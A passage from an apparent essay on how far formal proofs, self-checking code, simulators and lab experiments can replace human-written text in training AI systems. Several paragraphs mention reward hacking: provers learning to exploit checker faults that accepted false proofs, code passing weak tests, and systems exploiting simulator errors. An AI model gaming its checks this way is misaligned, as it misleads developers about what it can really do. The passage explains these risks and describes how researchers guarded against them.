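A checked proof can still prove a statement other than the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example of how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Written in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any valid-looking proof of it.

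Such mismatches are common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and in some cases it proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI didn't claim otherwise. The proofs are still usable as training data, but a developer who paired them with the papers would teach a model incorrect translations.

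A prover can also learn to exploit faults in the checker. Kripner and Straka found that an interactive interface to Lean skipped part of the usual check and accepted 12 false proofs that Lean itself would have rejected. Training on such proofs would teach the prover to produce more of them, so Kripner and Straka had every proof checked again outside the interface.

Lean's core has also had at least one serious bug, but running several independent checkers can guard against this. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ran such checks on Alpöge and Claude's proof within a day. They also used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Formal proofs checked this carefully are more reliable than any other training data, including published papers.

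### Code that checks itself

A computer can run code and compare its output with the right answer, so code offers a similar source of practice. Suppose that a model writes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, along with the input $[3, 1, 3]$. The computer runs the program and gets $[1, 3]$. This one run provides three exercises:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
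- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given several inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them.

Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, trains a model on exercises of these three kinds that the model generates itself. It needs no human-written exercises, and the computer supplies the answers. But it starts from Qwen models, which had already been trained on general text.

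These exercises are reliable because each has an exact answer, but ordinary programming tasks are harder to check. A program that returned $[1, 3]$ for every input would pass a test on the list above. More tests would catch that fault but might miss a subtler one. Longer tasks also depend on what a user wants, which a test may not capture.

Formal proofs can close part of this gap. According to *Growing Mathlib*, about half the articles in Isabelle's archive analyze or verify particular algorithms. A proof can show that a sorting program works on every possible list, while tests cover only some. But someone still has to state correctly what the program should do, which is difficult for most software. A developer with a restricted corpus could therefore generate a lot of reliable practice in algorithms, but much less in designing applications for people to use.

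### How much these systems still owe to general text

Results from provers support Silver and Sutton's case for experience that machines generate, but most of the strongest provers start from models trained on general text. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 88.1% of MiniF2F, a set of formal problems from competitions and undergraduate courses, and that Seed-Prover solves 99.6%. Both build on large language models, as does DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which starts from a model with 671 billion parameters.

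NanoProof is a better guide to what a restricted corpus can do. Kripner and Straka trained this billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from mathlib. The model also practiced on 96,967 statements that other models had translated, and it solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems. All training and the final evaluation took about $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

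The stronger provers also used far more compute, so the gap between 50.8% and 99.6% doesn't measure the value of general text. BFS-Prover solves 73% and starts from a model whose pretraining alone took about 2,000 times as much compute as NanoProof. Kripner and Straka also tried adding their 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub and saw no improvement, so at least in this experiment, the prover wasn't limited by a lack of human-written formal code.

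The translator is harder to replace. A developer could train one on papers, textbooks and formal libraries, though it would probably be weaker than one based on Gemini. Using a general model as the translator may be an acceptable compromise, because it would pass only formal statements to the prover, and these reveal much less about people than the rewritten prose in synthetic text does.

Some systems don't use translation. Google DeepMind trained the language model in AlphaGeometry 2, its geometry prover, from scratch on synthetic data. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the system could solve 83% of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But it relies on a separate engine built for geometry, and few other fields have anything comparable.

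The large proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence that a restricted corpus is enough, because the Claude models behind two of them are general-purpose. For Fermat's Last Theorem, dozens of Claude agents divided the work, checked each other's statements and discussed plans in English. In published excerpts of their reasoning, they recall arguments by Wiles, Ribet and Mazur, often imperfectly, and then work out the details. A model could learn those arguments from a corpus with papers and textbooks, but not from formal proofs alone, since most of these results weren't in any formal library until Claude added them.

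Novelty is another weak point of the third view, since a checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is important. NanoProof gets a higher reward for a shorter proof, but no extra reward for one that leads to new ideas. Provers avoid the problem by practicing on statements that people chose. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would answer a question that a mathematician asked in 1859. Human mathematics therefore still matters to a restricted corpus as a source of good questions, even after most proofs come from elsewhere. A million problems were enough for AlphaProof, which is far less than trillions of tokens.

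### Chemistry and biology

Proof checkers are of limited use in sciences that depend on measurement. Researchers have formalized parts of physics and chemistry in Lean, but Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. For the catalyst that kept 90% of its activity after 50 hours, Lean could confirm the arithmetic behind the 330-hour estimate, but not the assumption that the catalyst loses the same fraction of its activity every hour.

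Simulators are one way to produce more training data. Where scientists know the relevant equations, a program can calculate how a molecule bends or how heat spreads through a metal, and can generate as many examples as a developer's computing budget allows. This would work well for much of physics and engineering. In chemistry and biology, exact calculations are usually too slow, so simulators rely on approximations, and a system trained on their output learns the errors too. A system rewarded for good results in a simulator may even learn to produce designs that work only because of those errors.

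Another option is to train on measurements as well as text. Public archives hold trillions of letters of DNA sequence, along with large collections of protein structures and astronomical images. Apart from human genomes and medical records, most of this data contains little about people, so it would suit a restricted corpus. But a token of DNA can't replace a token of a biology paper, because a model could learn from sequences which mutations tend to occur together without learning how to explain a disease or plan an experiment.

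A developer could also let a system run its own experiments, for example in an automated laboratory. This is the closest equivalent to a proof checker, since the results show whether each prediction was right, but it is far slower. The fastest program in the Lean kernel arena checks all of mathlib in about a minute, while testing whether a catalyst still works after 50 hours takes 50 hours. A laboratory can test many catalysts at once, but it can't run a hundred million experiments to match the number of proofs AlphaProof generated. The papers that report past measurements therefore remain hard to replace for these sciences.
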